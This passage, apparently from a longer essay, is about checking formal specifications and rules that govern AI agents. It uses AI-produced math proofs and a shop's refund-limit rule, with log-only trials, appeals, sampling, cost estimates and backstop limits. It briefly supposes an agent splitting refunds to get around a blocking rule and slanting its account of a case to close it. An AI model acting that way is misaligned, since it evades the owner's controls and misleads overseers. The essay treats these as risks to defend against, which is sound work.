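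If people review statements only after the proofs arrive, they can face a long queue. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that these formal statements, about 156 in all, matched the original problems.

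### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

Even a statement that experts wrote carefully and published decades in advance can settle a different question from the one people care about most. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000, is whether a smooth flow under these equations can "blow up", meaning that some tiny part of the fluid reaches infinite speed.

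OpenAI's agents proved in September 2026 that it can. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the proof establishes statements C and D of the official problem, both of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Requiring the force to be smooth rules out an easier route. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built singular flows, but the forces they used were too badly behaved to count.

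Many mathematicians, though, cared more about a fluid with no outside force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, explained a similar distinction to Quanta Magazine. If a fluid has a boundary, the singularity may come from its interaction with the boundary, but without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Likewise, if an outside force acts on the fluid, the singularity may come from the force.

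OpenAI's result is still correct, and the official wording made clear that a force was allowed. But someone who heard only that "the Navier–Stokes problem" was solved could easily have believed that the unforced question was settled in September. An approved specification should therefore come with a note on the nearest questions it leaves open. The shop's note might read, "This rule limits the total refunded on one order, but not the total a customer can get back across several orders."

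### A trial without blocking

An approved rule can still surprise people, so it should first run in a mode that only records decisions, such as log-only mode in AWS's AgentCore. That mode applies to a whole policy engine, so a shop that wants to try one new rule while enforcing others may need a separate test setup. The shop also needs to keep its existing protection during the trial, because a rule in log-only mode blocks nothing.

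The rarer the mistake the shop wants to catch, the longer the trial needs to be. If the rule would wrongly refuse one refund request in 200, a trial of about 600 requests has a 95% chance of recording at least one such refusal. A shop with 40 refund requests a day would need 15 days.

Reading the refusals shows only where the rule is too strict. Checking whether it is too loose means looking at the refunds it allowed, and the two $60 refunds look harmless one at a time. A simple method is to add up the allowed refunds by each field in the log (order, customer, day, payment card) and read the largest totals. The $120 refunded without approval then appears in the totals by order, even if nobody had thought of split refunds.

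The trial can't show how an agent behaves once the rule starts to block it. An agent that has never had to wait for a manager has had no reason to split a refund. The shop should therefore check the totals again a few weeks after it switches the rule on.

### Refusals, appeals and exceptions

For each refusal, the shop should record the call, the version of the rule and what happened next. A customer or employee who thinks a refusal is wrong needs a way to appeal to a person who can approve that one refund without changing the rule. That person should look at the order itself, not just the agent's account of it, since the agent may have an incentive to close the case.

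The appeals are also evidence about the rule. If managers overturn 30 of 40 refusals, the rule is probably too strict, though the managers may be approving whatever reaches them. A few planted appeals that they ought to reject would help show which is true. Almost nobody appeals when a refund is allowed, so the shop also has to keep sampling the allowed refunds.

An appeal also has to be fast enough for the decision. A customer can wait a day for a refund, but the pilots in Warsaw had seconds. When there is so little time, the designers must decide in advance whether a person can override the rule immediately. If they allow it, they must accept that the person may override the rule wrongly.

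If the same exception keeps coming up, someone will want to make it permanent. A permanent exception is another rule, so it needs its own review. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on managing the identities of software and AI agents, advises companies to link each version of a policy to its approval record and to recheck exceptions on a fixed schedule. Giving every exception an expiry date would be stricter, because forgotten exceptions would lapse instead of staying in force.

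### When to check again

A rule can become wrong without anyone editing it.

| What changes | Example | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The owner raises the limit to $150 | The translation, and the owner's verdicts on old cases |
| A tool | The refund tool starts counting in cents | Units, inputs and definitions |
| The available actions | The agent can now give store credit | What the rule leaves unrestricted |
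| The agent | The shop installs a stronger model | Totals in the log, for new ways around the rule |
| The world | Customers start returning items one at a time | A new random sample of refunds |

Any change to the text should create a new version that needs a new approval. Before approval, a solver can find cases that the old and new versions decide differently, and software can rerun every case the owner has already judged. If the new version contradicts an old verdict, the owner should decide whether the new version is wrong or the policy has changed.

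Mathematicians revise their specifications too. According to Tao, the original statement of Erdős problem 728 was faulty, and people reconstructed a version in its intended spirit only a few months before AI tools solved it. Google DeepMind's library keeps both versions of problem 124, each with its own source, so readers can tell which one Aristotle proved. Epoch AI removed two problems from another of its benchmarks in July 2026 because the programs that checked the answers did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

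### How much checking a rule deserves

Checking takes people's time, so a shop can't run the full procedure on every rule. How much checking a rule gets should depend on how often it will apply and whether anyone can undo its mistakes.

A rough calculation is enough for losses that money can repair. The expected loss is p × n × a × L, where p is the chance that the rule is wrong, n is the number of times it applies before anyone notices, a is the share of those uses that the mistake affects, and L is the loss each time. A check that catches a share d of wrong rules is worth paying for if it costs less than d times the expected loss.

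Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shop's rule wrongly allows split refunds. The rule will apply to 10,000 refunds before anyone notices the mistake, 1% of them involve a split, and each split costs $60. A wrong rule would then cost $6,000, so the expected loss is $300. A review that catches 65% of wrong rules is worth up to $195, enough to pay for a few hours of somebody's time.

Monitoring reduces n. If someone reads one refund in 20 together with the order's history, and recognises a split when they see one, they will find the first after about 2,000 refunds on average. The loss from a wrong rule then falls from $6,000 to $1,200, and the review beforehand is worth only $39. When mistakes cost little and can be reversed, finding them quickly can replace much of the effort of preventing them.

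This reasoning fails for irreversible harm, such as a deleted medical record or a published secret, because discovering the harm early does not undo it.

| | The rule applies a few times | The rule applies thousands of times |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are easy to undo | Machine checks, and one explicit English sentence for the owner | Also distinguishing examples, a log-only trial and regular samples |
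| Mistakes are hard to undo | A person approves each action | All of these checks, separate readers with planted errors, and a second limit outside the rule |

If an irreversible action happens only a few times, asking a person each time takes less work than perfecting a rule, and so few requests shouldn't make anyone less attentive. The number of uses should include those of every copy of the rule. A software company that sells the same refund rule to 500 shops should check it as if one shop were going to use it 500 times as often.

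The second limit should be simple and shouldn't depend on the same translation. The shop could keep only $500 a day in the account the agent pays refunds from. The bank doesn't need to know what an order is or what "approved" means, and the limit would hold even if every reader had approved the wrong rule.
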